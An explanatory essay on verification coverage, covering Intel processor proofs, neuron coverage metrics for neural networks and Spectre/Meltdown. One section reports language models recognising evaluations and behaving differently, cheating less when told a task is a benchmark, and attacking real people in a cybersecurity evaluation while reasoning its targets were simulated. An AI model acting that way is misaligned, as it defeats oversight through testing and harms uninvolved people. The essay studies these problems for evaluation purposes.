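Intel also used formal proof on a large scale for the first time in a project of this kind. It concentrated on floating-point arithmetic (calculations with fractional numbers) and instruction decoding, where earlier chips had shipped with bugs. By tape-out the team had more than 10,000 proofs and had found over 100 bugs this way. Bentley believes about 20 of these would not have turned up in any other checking before manufacture.

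One error was in multiplication. When the processor was set to round up, it could mishandle the rounding if the bits of both numbers fitted a particular pattern. Intel put the odds at about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰ for random numbers. By the rule of three, a tester would need 1.5 × 10²¹ random multiplications for a 95% chance of seeing the error. Even a finished 1.5 GHz chip doing one multiplication per clock cycle would take about 32,000 years. Coverage would have helped only if someone had put that pattern of bits on the coverage list, and nobody had a reason to do so before the proof failed. Bentley thought an error like this could have led to another recall like the one in 1994.

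Proof also found errors outside arithmetic. Schubert (2003), in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors*, describes a deadlock (parts of the chip waiting for each other forever) that took 21 clock cycles to develop. It involved more than one cluster and code by several designers, none of whom could easily have foreseen it. Intel used simulation to remove most bugs quickly, then proof to remove the rest from the riskiest functions. Schubert reports that, by 2003, nobody had found a design error in the parts of the chip that Intel had formally verified.

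### Why the percentages were informative

Each item on Intel's functional coverage lists represented something that engineers intended the chip to do or withstand. For example, the Pentium 4 reduced heat by stopping the clock in parts that had no work to do, and engineers listed around 350 conditions under which this should happen. A monitor for each condition recorded whether it had arisen and checked that the part had powered down. If a condition had not arisen in testing, a specific planned feature was untested, and an engineer could work out how to test it. Items on lists generated from structure alone, as in code coverage or the neuron coverage that researchers later devised for neural networks, do not represent intended behavior in this way.

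Reaching a situation is also of little use unless engineers can tell whether the chip handled it correctly. Random tests have no answers worked out in advance, so engineers compare the design with a reference model. The Alpha's reference model was a program that represented everything software could observe and left out internal details such as the caches. This simplicity kept it almost free of bugs and made it more than 100 times as fast as the RTL simulation.

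Intel used a reference model on the first Pentium 4 chips too. For each random sequence of instructions, a simulator calculated what the memory should contain at the end, and the test passed if the real chip produced the same contents. By early 2001, Intel had run about 10 billion of these tests, each 10,000 instructions long.

A reference model can miss errors that do not affect the answers. For example, a part of the chip that fails to power down wastes electricity but still computes correctly, so Intel needed separate checks for power saving. Engineers also ran the same tests with power saving on and off, and required the two runs to match in every clock cycle. They could then detect when power saving had disturbed the chip's behaviour, even where nobody had worked out the right answer.

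### Situations missing from the list

Coverage percentages are measured against a list, and the list contains only what someone thought to include. Three bugs that reached the first Alpha chips involved bypasses, which are shortcuts that data takes under very specific timing conditions. Kantrowitz and Noack say they would have noticed the lack of testing if their coverage analysis had included bypasses. Another bug escaped because the code meant to detect it was faulty.

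Of the 360 late bugs in Banias, 160 were in functions missing from the coverage list, mostly because the team had postponed testing features such as power saving. Another 37 were in listed functions, but in cases the engineers had overlooked. Together these make up 55% of the late bugs, compared with 5% from studying the gaps. A longer list does not always help, though. Gluska's team once listed several million combinations of consecutive bus transactions (transfers between the processor and the rest of the computer), found the gaps impossible to interpret, and replaced the list with several smaller ones.

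Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that coverage modelling and analysis was one of the leading uses of AI in verification in the 2026 industry survey. An AI system that works from an incomplete specification may still miss the same situations as the engineers who wrote the specification.

Some Pentium 4 bugs reached buyers despite all this testing. The revision history in *Intel Pentium 4 Processor Specification Update*, by Intel (2008), indicates that the list of known defects had 40 entries when the chip went on sale. Several of these defects appeared only when two unusual events coincided. For example, the system could hang if an uncorrectable error occurred during a bus lock, which temporarily gives one processor sole use of the connection to memory.

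## Coverage measures for neural networks

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because the program that runs the network performs the same operations whatever the input is. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single random input was enough to execute 100% of the code for most of the networks they tested. One photograph of an empty road could therefore give a driving network complete code coverage. What a network does with its input depends on its weights, so Pei and colleagues proposed measuring the share of neurons that the tests activate, which also depends on the weights.

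### Neuron coverage

A neuron counts as active for an input if its output is above a chosen threshold t, such as 0. The neuron coverage of a set of tests is

(number of neurons with an output above t for at least one test) ÷ (total number of neurons)

If a network has eight neurons and a picture of a red car activates five of them, neuron coverage is 62.5%. Another picture raises coverage only if it activates at least one of the other three. In tests, a single random input executed all of a network's code but activated fewer than 10% of its neurons.

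Pei and colleagues wanted tests to reach unusual combinations of features. In their example, a network that tells faces from cars has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red things. The network might mistake a clown for a car, and random test pictures will rarely include a red nose. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so pictures of an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without testing a red nose.

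DeepXplore is also a program for generating tests. It takes several networks that do the same job and an input on which they agree, then changes the input in small steps that increase this score:

(the other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ × (one network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (output of a neuron that no test has activated yet)

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between making the networks disagree and raising coverage. If the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. On 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, the program found thousands of inputs that caused disagreement. One driving network correctly steered left in one picture but steered right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version. The tests also reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs.

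But the errors are weak evidence for neuron coverage, because most of the score directly rewards disagreement. Pei and colleagues warned that high coverage alone might not produce many errors.

Complete coverage can miss a failure even in a network of two neurons. Suppose the network controls a heat alarm that must sound above 50 °C, and the temperature x ranges from 0 to 100 °C. The neurons compute N₁ = ReLU(x − 50) and N₂ = ReLU(x − 80), and the alarm sounds when the score N₁ − 4 × N₂ is positive.

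| Temperature (°C) | N₁ | N₂ | Score | Alarm | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent | Yes |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Sounds | Yes |
| 85 | 35 | 5 | 15 | Sounds | Yes |
| 95 | 45 | 15 | −15 | Silent | No |

Tests at 20, 60 and 85 °C all pass and activate both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. But the alarm does not sound at 90 °C or above, when it is most needed. The failure depends on how strongly N₂ responds, and neuron coverage records only whether it responds.

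### Finer measures

*DeepGauge* (2018) introduced measures that account for how strongly neurons respond. They use each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data. K-multisection coverage divides the range between these outputs into k sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage counts how often the tests push a neuron below its minimum or above its maximum, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the cases above the maximum.

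In the heat alarm, N₂ ranges from 0 to 20. With k = 2, k-multisection coverage requires at least one test that puts N₂ in the upper half of its range. This happens only above 90 °C, so the measure would have exposed the failure.

Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation standards require for the most critical aircraft software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4" as an example. Its three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough to satisfy MC/DC.

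| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | True |
| 2 | False | False | True | False |
| 3 | False | True | True | True |
| 4 | True | False | False | False |

Only the condition on a changes between tests 1 and 2, and the decision changes with it. The same is true of b between tests 2 and 3, and of c between tests 1 and 4.

Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Their sign-sign coverage requires a pair of inputs for every connection between two neurons. The earlier neuron must switch on or off between the two inputs while the rest of its layer stays the same, and the later neuron must switch too. They prove that this requirement is stronger than neuron coverage. It also takes more work to satisfy, since two layers of 1,000 neurons have 2,000 neurons but a million connections.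 *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) applies the conditions to groups of neurons to make large networks manageable.

Sign-sign coverage would also expose the heat alarm's failure, because N₂ can switch the alarm off only at 90 °C or more. But it can miss the failure if the specification changes slightly. Suppose a reading above 95 °C means the sensor is broken, so the alarm should stay silent. Tests at 20, 60 and 98 °C now all pass, and they reach 100% on neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage with k = 2, and sign-sign coverage. The alarm still fails between 90 and 95 °C. A larger k would catch this failure too, but only because the network has a single input. In a network that takes thousands of pixels, a vast number of pictures put a neuron in the same section of its range.

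### Early experiments on image networks

Much of the early evidence came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. *DeepGauge* tested five networks and found that adding adversarial examples from four attack methods clearly raised coverage on its measures. It concluded that the measures could help judge how thorough a set of tests is.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) argues that earlier work probably credited coverage with errors that adversarial search had found. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible behaviour into many small regions. In a preliminary study, Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while natural inputs were very sparse. A program that searches for adversarial examples can therefore find them almost anywhere, whether or not it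 also aims for coverage. DeepXplore's score combines both aims, so it is open to this objection.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of coverage more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified existing attack algorithms to also reward activating more neurons. Higher neuron coverage led to tests that found fewer defects, used less natural-looking inputs, and produced answers more biased towards certain classes.

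Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-driven test generation with attacks that follow the network's gradients. The coverage-driven method was worse at finding defects and at making the network more robust through retraining. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with a larger model and higher-resolution images, and confirmed these findings. However, they also found that retraining on examples from gradient attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods had found, so the two approaches seem to find partly different defects.

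### Coverage in language models

Most of this work was on image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tried seven coverage measures on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. These models are old and small by current standards, but the experiment has a control, which makes the results easier to interpret.

For the classification tasks, they began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then made two altered sets of the same size, one with changes that left the model's answer the same and one with changes that made it wrong. In a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed the answer. Any new text can raise coverage, so they compared how much the error-causing texts raised it with how much the harmless ones did. For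 BERT-type models, the difference was small.

| Measure | Rise from harmless changes (percentage points) | Rise from changes that cause errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 19.4 | 20.1 |

Ren and colleagues put the average advantage of the error-causing texts at 0.32%. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help find errors. The result also suggests that adversarial examples may have raised coverage in the *DeepGauge* experiment mainly because they were new inputs.

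With a threshold of 0.25, the 5,000 original texts activated 100% of BERT's neurons, and BERT classified every text correctly. As with the hypothetical heat alarm, full coverage did not rule out failures, because small changes to the same texts could still make BERT fail.

Using coverage to guide test generation helped a little, increasing the number of adversarial examples by 4.56% according to the study's abstract but 3.35% according to its introduction.

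Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. On classification tasks, the measures ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. In 30 of 33 cases, they also gave higher scores to tests that covered two classes instead of one. An engineer could use coverage to notice that a large set of tests mostly repeats itself, without labeling any of them.

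Researchers have also tried to fix the measures. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) identify the neurons that matter most to the network's output and measure how well the tests cover them. They report good results on several image networks. Ren and colleagues left this measure out of their comparison because they consider calculating importance impractical in many testing situations.

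Another measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), is based on how the outputs of the neurons in a layer vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise NLC for breaking the basic rules that adding a test should never lower coverage and that the order of the tests should not matter. Ren and colleagues encountered both problems. On Llama-2, for instance, adding one set of adversarial texts lowered NLC from 0.180 to 0.162. Kim and colleagues also doubt that the original evaluation of NLC ranked its test sets correctly by quality. Ren and colleagues based their test of variety on that evaluation, so their more favourable results may also be in doubt.

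### Why covering neurons is not very informative

Unlike the conditions on the Pentium 4's coverage lists, a neuron does not stand for anything engineers planned. So if no test has activated a neuron, engineers cannot tell which behaviour is untested or what the network should do. Pei and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron does not always correspond to one object or property, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

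Low neuron coverage shows that some of a network's weights are untested, in the same sense as a line of code that has never run. If a ReLU neuron is inactive in every test, its output is always zero, so the weights that carry it to the next layer have no effect on any result. High coverage is much less informative, because a network's answer depends on which neurons are active together and how strongly.

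A more meaningful list might consist of learned features, which are patterns of activity that researchers have matched to recognisable concepts. Engineers could then see that their tests had never activated the feature for, say, road signs. But *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a problem for any list that comes from the network itself. High coverage shows that the tests exercise much of what the network learned in training, which may only mean that the tests and the training data have the same biases. If the training pictures included no pedestrians in wheelchairs, the network may have no feature for them, and the tests could cover the whole list without showing the network a wheelchair.

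### Covering the input domain

Engineers can avoid this problem by listing the situations the network will face. For an automated vehicle, the conditions in which the system has to work are called its operational design domain. Engineers can describe the domain with factors such as weather, light and type of road, then count the values and combinations that the tests include. This requires no understanding of the weights, and the same list works for any network that does the same job.

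Suppose engineers choose four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five types of road, four ranges of speed and three kinds of pedestrian clothing. These form 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 720 combinations. If that is too many to test, engineers can instead cover every pair of values, as Kantrowitz and Noack did with pairs of traps on the Alpha. Each test covers ten of the 143 pairs but only one of the 20 pairs of road type and speed, so at least 20 tests are necessary.

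A gap in this list, such as the lack of any test in fog at night, is easy to understand. Pei and colleagues mention a crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a trailer because it was white against a bright sky and rode high off the ground. A list that combined vehicle colour, sky brightness and ride height would have included such a case. But someone would have had to think of those factors first, and in Intel's Banias processor many of the late bugs were in functions that nobody had put on the coverage list.

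A second weakness is that a network can behave differently on two inputs from the same category. DeepXplore's driving network steered in opposite directions on two road pictures that differed only slightly in brightness, and a list of conditions would probably put both under "daylight". Engineers therefore need many tests for each combination. By the rule of three, 300 random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate within one combination is below 1%. Testing all 720 combinations this way requires 216,000 tests. The result holds only if the tests are typical of the inputs the network will meet under those conditions.

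The input domain of a general-purpose language model is much harder to describe, since people can ask it about anything and use it for many kinds of work. Testers usually pick a few scenarios where misbehavior would be especially dangerous. For example, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether the models would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). In an account of later, similar tests, UK AISI points out that it tries only a limited number of scenarios.

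### When a model can recognise a test

All these coverage measures assume that the object behaves the same way under test as it does in use. Chips generally do, because a processor's response to an instruction depends on its inputs and stored state, not on whether an engineer is running a test. If a chip has a special test mode, its designers added it and documented it.

Recent language models may not satisfy it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving consistently whether or not the model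 believes it is being tested. A model that recognises every test would still give reliable results if it were perfectly invariant.

There is some evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic examined internal activity in Mythos 5.2 during the company's own behavioural tests, and a judge model scored how far this awareness had shaped Mythos 5.2's choices. In 43% of the transcripts, the score was at least 6 out of 10, the level at which the internal evidence links the awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

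In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The work took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, so peralice describes the results as very tentative. If they hold more widely, a test that the model recognises could understate its rate of cheating by a factor of nearly five.

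This kind of recognition leaves a gap that more scenarios cannot fill. Suppose a tester adds "the model believes it is being tested" to the list of factors, with the values yes and no. If the model recognises every test, the tester will never cover a situation with the value no, however many tests they run. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that a model that is capable of deception and recognises evaluations could appear harmless in testing and behave differently once people use it.

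A model can also mistake real use for a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues simulated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour is less reassuring if the model knew it was being tested.

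Apollo Research argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal activity, partly to detect when the model is aware of being tested but does not mention it in its written reasoning. Testers could also alter that activity to make the model less likely to treat a situation as a test. Evaluators have already used this technique, called steering, on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Steering gives testers a way to approximate the missing "no" cases, where the model does not think it is being tested, but they have to find the right activity to alter, and the altered model may differ from the original in other ways.

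## Intel's formal verification of the Core i7 execution cluster

Intel used proof in addition to a full programme of testing on the Pentium 4. For the execution cluster, a large block of the Core i7 launched in 2008, proof became the main way of finding bugs before manufacture. The cluster does the calculations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the simple steps that the processor breaks each program instruction into. It handles whole-number and floating-point arithmetic, memory addresses and jumps within a program. Kaivola and colleagues, who did the work, still used simulation to catch early mistakes and ran a moderate number of stress tests, but they dropped coverage-driven testing entirely.

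Intel's team had a practical reason for replacing tests with proof instead of using both. If a team tests a block thoroughly, the tests find most of the bugs and get most of the credit, and finding the few that remain by proof takes a lot of work. Proving half of a block doesn't save much testing either. Tests aimed at listed situations also reach unlisted ones by chance, and testers lose some of that coverage if they stop aiming for the situations already covered by proof.

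### Simulating with formulas

An ordinary simulation sets each input to 0 or 1. A symbolic simulation gives the input a name instead, and each gate then produces a formula. O'Leary (2016), in *Chips with Confidence*, uses a circuit that adds two bits, p and q, as an example. One symbolic run produces these formulas for its two outputs:

carry = p AND q

sum = (p AND NOT q) OR (NOT p AND q)

A tool can compare the formulas with the specification of addition for all values of p and q at once, where ordinary simulation would need four runs. For an instruction with two 80-bit inputs, one symbolic run can replace 2¹⁶⁰ ordinary ones if the formulas don't become too large for the computer.

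To keep the formulas small, engineers set signals that should not matter to X, which stands for "unknown". 0 AND X is 0, because the answer is 0 whatever X is, but 1 AND X is X. Similarly, 1 OR X is 1 and 0 OR X is X. Suppose the carry shares an output wire with another unit, and a control signal s selects between them:

output = (s AND carry) OR (NOT s AND other)

If s is 1 and the other unit's signal is X, the output is (1 AND carry) OR (0 AND X), which simplifies to the carry. The engineer has proved that the result is right whatever the other unit does, without simulating that unit.

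However, X discards information. If the carry and the other signal are both 1, the real output is 1 for either value of s. With s set to X, the simulation computes (X AND 1) OR (X AND 1), which is X, and so allows an output of 0 that can never occur. The simulation is therefore an over-approximation, and a failed proof may be a false alarm. A property proved with X still holds for every combination of real values, as *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) explains.

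Intel's simulations start with the unknown value X in every register of the cluster and on most of its inputs. A proof therefore applies to a microinstruction whatever the chip did before it arrived, and engineers do not have to explore the enormous number of states that the chip's memory can hold.

### The statement to prove

A microinstruction enters the cluster through one of several ports, reads its source data, and writes back a result some clock cycles later. For every microinstruction op and every port p that could execute it, Kaivola and colleagues set out to prove this statement, in which ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies":

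D(p, op) ∧ D_E(p, op) ∧ D_I(p, op) ⇒ wb(p) = spec(op, src(p))

In words, if three sets of constraints hold, the written-back result wb equals the result the specification gives for the source data src. D contains basic constraints, which would include the control signals that request this microinstruction. D_E contains constraints on what the environment, meaning the neighbouring clusters, may send. D_I contains constraints on the cluster's internal control signals. For example, if op adds whole numbers and the sources are 2 and 3, the result must be 5, and a single proof covers this and every other pair of sources.

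Writing the 2,700 specifications was a large job. The team started from Intel's informal description of its processor instructions, which filled two volumes. Internal helper microinstructions, which programmers never use directly, were the hardest to specify because their documentation was often imprecise. Engineers also had to decide which results could be left undefined. Even where the manual permitted any value, older software might rely on the value that earlier chips had always produced.

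The constraints are necessary because designers optimise a circuit for the conditions they expect, often until the code is, in the words of Kaivola and colleagues, "almost wrong". Without the constraints, many correct circuits would fail the proof. When a proof failed, engineers corrected the specification or added a missing constraint, and repeated this until the proof succeeded or they found a fault in the design. They also had to justify the constraints, because one that is too strict excludes situations that really occur, and the proof can then succeed even though the chip has a bug.

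### Dividing the problem

The team first divided the verification problem at the cluster's boundary. The caches lie in the neighbouring memory cluster, so the team could leave out their workings and model only the addresses and data that cross between the two. Within the execution cluster, engineers wrote a separate proof for each microinstruction and port, so each simulation needed only the logic used by one operation. They could verify most microinstructions this way in a single run from inputs to outputs, but they had to split the proofs for some arithmetic operations further.

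To add the floating-point numbers 1.5 × 2¹⁰ and 1.25 × 2⁷, a circuit first shifts the second number three places to the right so that the two line up. If both exponents are variables, the formulas used for verification have to describe every possible shift at once. Engineers therefore split the inputs into cases by the difference between the exponents, according to *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* (Kaivola and Bar Kama, 2022). The shift is then known in each case, and the cases together cover all inputs.

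Multiplication is harder because the formulas grow exponentially with the number of bits, so engineers divide the calculation into stages and prove each one separately. *Relational STE and Theorem Proving for Formal Verification of Industrial Circuit Designs* (O'Leary, Kaivola and Melham) describes the method for Intel's whole-number multipliers. The circuit rewrites one number using digits that may be negative, multiplies each digit by the other number, and adds these partial products according to their place value. To compute 7 × 5 in base 4, for example, it can write 7 as 2 × 4 − 1. The digits are 2 and −1, the partial products are 10 and −5, and the sum is 4 × 10 − 5 = 35.

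For sources S₁ and S₂, digits Bᵢ and base 2ᵏ, engineers prove three equations about the circuit:

1. S₁ = Σ Bᵢ × 2ᵏⁱ (the digits represent the first number)
2. Pᵢ = Bᵢ × S₂ (each partial product is correct)
3. product = Σ Pᵢ × 2ᵏⁱ (the circuit adds them correctly)

Substituting the second equation into the third gives product = S₂ × Σ Bᵢ × 2ᵏⁱ, which equals S₁ × S₂ by the first equation. For N digits, the proof takes N + 2 symbolic simulations: one for the digits, one for each partial product and one for the sum. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, then combines the results.

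Engineers keep the last simulation manageable by placing new variables on the wires that carry the partial products, instead of the large formulas from the previous stage. But these variables can take combinations of values that no multiplication would produce, so the proof needs an extra assumption that the sum is never below the smallest possible product. The theorem prover derives this assumption from the first two equations.

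The Core i7 team reused the strategy that Kaivola and Narasimhan had applied to the Pentium 4 in *Formal Verification of the Pentium 4 Floating-Point Multiplier*. For division and square roots, which repeat similar steps many times, engineers proved each step separately and then combined the proofs. In a divider like the 1994 Pentium's, for example, they could prove that every step keeps the remainder between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor. That chip's faulty lookup table would have failed this check.

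### An invariant with 800 parts

Starting every register at X, the unknown value, makes control logic harder to verify because the simulation includes states that the real chip can never reach. Suppose three flags start at 100, and each clock cycle moves the pattern one place to the right, to 010, then 001, then back to 100. Only one flag is ever on in the real chip. A simulation that starts from an unknown state also allows 111, so a proof that relies on only one flag being on will fail.

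Engineers exclude such states with an invariant, a condition that is true when the chip starts and that every clock cycle preserves. Finding one can take several attempts. Suppose a proof requires only that the second and third flags are never both on. This is true of the real chip, but it is not an invariant, because the pattern 110 satisfies it and the next pattern, 011, does not. The engineer has to prove the stronger condition that exactly one flag is on, which, once true, stays true as the pattern moves.

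The Core i7 team wrote one such condition, I, for the control logic of the whole cluster. They proved that it held after the chip's start-up sequence and that every cycle preserved it. They then proved, for each microinstruction and port, that it implied the internal constraints used earlier:

D(p, op) ∧ D_E(p, op) ∧ I ∧ I_E ⇒ D_I(p, op)

I_E is a similar condition on the signals that enter the cluster. The invariant I had roughly 800 parts, largely because the Core i7 saved power by stopping the clock in idle logic. If every clock ran all the time, a restriction on the inputs would spread through the registers by itself within a few cycles. But a register with a stopped clock keeps its old value, so engineers had to state and prove the restriction for that register separately. Kaivola and colleagues describe the two hardest parts of the work as finding invariants, which they call "something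 of a black art", and predicting how large the formulas would become.

### Testing the assumptions

The internal constraints followed from the invariant, but the environment constraints concerned other clusters that the team had not verified. For instance, an engineer might assume that the scheduling cluster never sends two operations whose results need the same output wires in the same cycle. If the scheduler can do this, the proof does not cover that case.

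Intel's software translated every environment constraint into a checker, code that watches the relevant signals during a simulation and reports any violation. The checkers ran alongside the ordinary full-chip tests, in which the real RTL of the neighbouring clusters produced the signals. This took little extra work, since other teams were running those tests anyway. Kaivola and colleagues found the method extremely useful for removing constraints that were wrong or too strict. Engineers first translated the constraints by hand, on the Pentium 4, and later automated the process.

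The checkers could also reveal mistakes outside the cluster. A microinstruction often takes several cycles longer to update a register than another takes to read it, so the team had to assume that nothing would read a register during an update. If a checker found a violation of this assumption in simulation, the cause could be microcode that didn't wait for the update to finish.

Because these checks rely on testing, they can miss a rare violation. The case for the cluster's correctness therefore combined proofs of its own logic with tests of how neighbouring units behaved.

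### Cost and missed bugs

Five to eight people worked on the project at any one time, for a total of about 20 person-years. This was about the same staffing as a typical testing team for one cluster, or perhaps slightly more. Some of the proofs ran nightly on the latest version of the design and the full set ran weekly, using a fraction of the computing time that simulation would have taken.

Three bugs in the execution cluster reached the first chips, fewer than in any other Core i7 cluster. Before tape-out, tests of the full chip caught two more that the proofs should have found.

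| Missed bug | Where engineers found it | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster signalled an event incorrectly when it passed negative infinity directly to a store operation | Manufactured chip | The specification left this condition undefined |
| When two threads (instruction streams sharing a core) each sent a mode setting at the same moment, both received the same one | Manufactured chip | Engineers had not yet verified this logic |
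| Certain loads at the edge of the valid address range produced the wrong type of fault | Manufactured chip | The protocol between two clusters was wrong |
| A floating-point operation wrongly reported a loss of precision | Full-chip tests | The specification and the RTL both came from an earlier project and lacked an intended change |
| Reading certain stored constants corrupted the result of a later comparison | Full-chip tests | Engineers had not yet verified this logic |

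Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five misses to incorrect specifications and two to unfinished proofs. None came from an error in the proof method. They think automatically comparing their specifications with the reference model used in simulation would probably have caught at least two of the three specification errors.

The address fault shows the limits of verifying one cluster at a time. The execution and memory clusters followed an agreed protocol for these loads, and the execution cluster implemented its side correctly. But the protocol led to a general protection fault where Intel's instruction set required a stack segment fault. A proof that the cluster obeyed the protocol could not reveal this, since the protocol was part of the specification. To find the error, engineers would have had to compare the combined behaviour of both clusters with the instruction set. Full-chip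 simulation makes that comparison, but no test exposed the error before tape-out.

The false report of lost precision had a different cause. The specification was supposed to be independent of the design, but both had inherited the same outdated behaviour, so they matched even though both were wrong.

The low number of escapes is good evidence that proof can replace coverage-driven testing for this cluster, but the comparison with other clusters is not controlled. The clusters do different jobs, and arithmetic is unusually easy to specify. The proofs of control logic were also late, and most of the work on stored state came after the first tape-out.

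### Knowledge that the engineers supplied

The symbolic simulator needed only the circuit, but people had to supply most of the rest of what the verification required, and they relied heavily on their knowledge of how the processor worked.

| What the proofs needed | Where engineers got it |
|---|---|
| A specification of each microinstruction | Instruction manuals, arithmetic standards and earlier projects |
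| The signals and clock cycles that carry sources and results | The structure of the RTL |
| Constraints on neighbouring clusters | Documented interfaces, failed proofs and violations in simulation |
| Cases and intermediate stages for arithmetic | The algorithm that the designers had chosen |
| The invariant | Understanding of the control logic and its clocks |
| An order for the variables that keeps formulas small | Experience with each kind of operation |

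Bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through a network layer by layer, also needs only the network itself. But the multiplication proof works because engineers knew which wires carry partial products and could divide the proof there. A trained network has no comparable place to divide a proof, because its intermediate values have no assigned meanings.

Some of this knowledge becomes unnecessary if the problem is small enough. Kaivola and Bar Kama verified a new set of Intel operations on 16-bit floating-point numbers without intermediate stages, even for multiplication and division. The formulas still grew exponentially, but they started from far fewer bits. The time to set up the proof for an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third fell from several quarters to a couple of weeks. Division and square roots took six to eight weeks. These proofs still needed case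 splits, and the team used an automatic method to find which parts of the circuit mattered in each clock cycle and set everything else to X.

The work quickly found some very obscure bugs. In one, three particular inputs gave an exact result just below the smallest number the format represents at full precision. Rounding should have raised the result to that number, but the circuit returned zero.

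### Routine use after the Core i7

Seger reports in *Formal Hardware Verification* that by 2015 Intel routinely proved the correctness of all of the more than 3,000 microinstructions in this cluster, and that proof was its main method of verifying the cluster before manufacture. Kaivola and Bar Kama put the number at over 5,000 in a typical design by 2022. Reusing proofs made this practical. O'Leary reports that many of them descended from the Pentium 4, and that the effort of proving a design once matters less than that of proving it again after each change.

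The method has not spread as easily to the rest of the chip. Seger warns that proofs divided into stages break easily when the design changes, that control logic is hard to describe accurately, and that tool capacity has grown more slowly than the designs. O'Leary adds that engineers can write clear mathematical specifications for arithmetic, but usually have only English text, tables and diagrams for other functions. The effort of modelling a block's neighbours also discourages people from using proof.

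### Spectre and Meltdown

Researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks in January 2018. Intel responded that reports of a bug or flaw were incorrect. The attacks did not require the processor to compute a wrong answer.

Spectre exploits the guesses that processors make to save time. If a program has to wait for data before it knows which instructions come next, the processor guesses and carries on. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, describe an attack on code that checks whether a position x lies within a list before reading the list at x:

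1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid positions, so that the processor learns to expect the check to pass.
2. The attacker then supplies a position outside the list, where a secret byte is stored. Suppose the byte is 83.
3. While waiting to complete the check, the processor guesses that it will pass and reads the secret. The next instruction uses the secret to choose where to read in a second list, so the processor loads entry 83 of that list into its cache.
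4. The check fails, and the processor discards both results. But entry 83 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 entries. Entry 83 is much faster than the others, which reveals the secret.

Meltdown used a weakness specific to Intel processors. When a program tried to read protected memory, the attempt caused a fault, but later instructions could use the data before the processor stopped them. Those instructions also left a trace in the cache.

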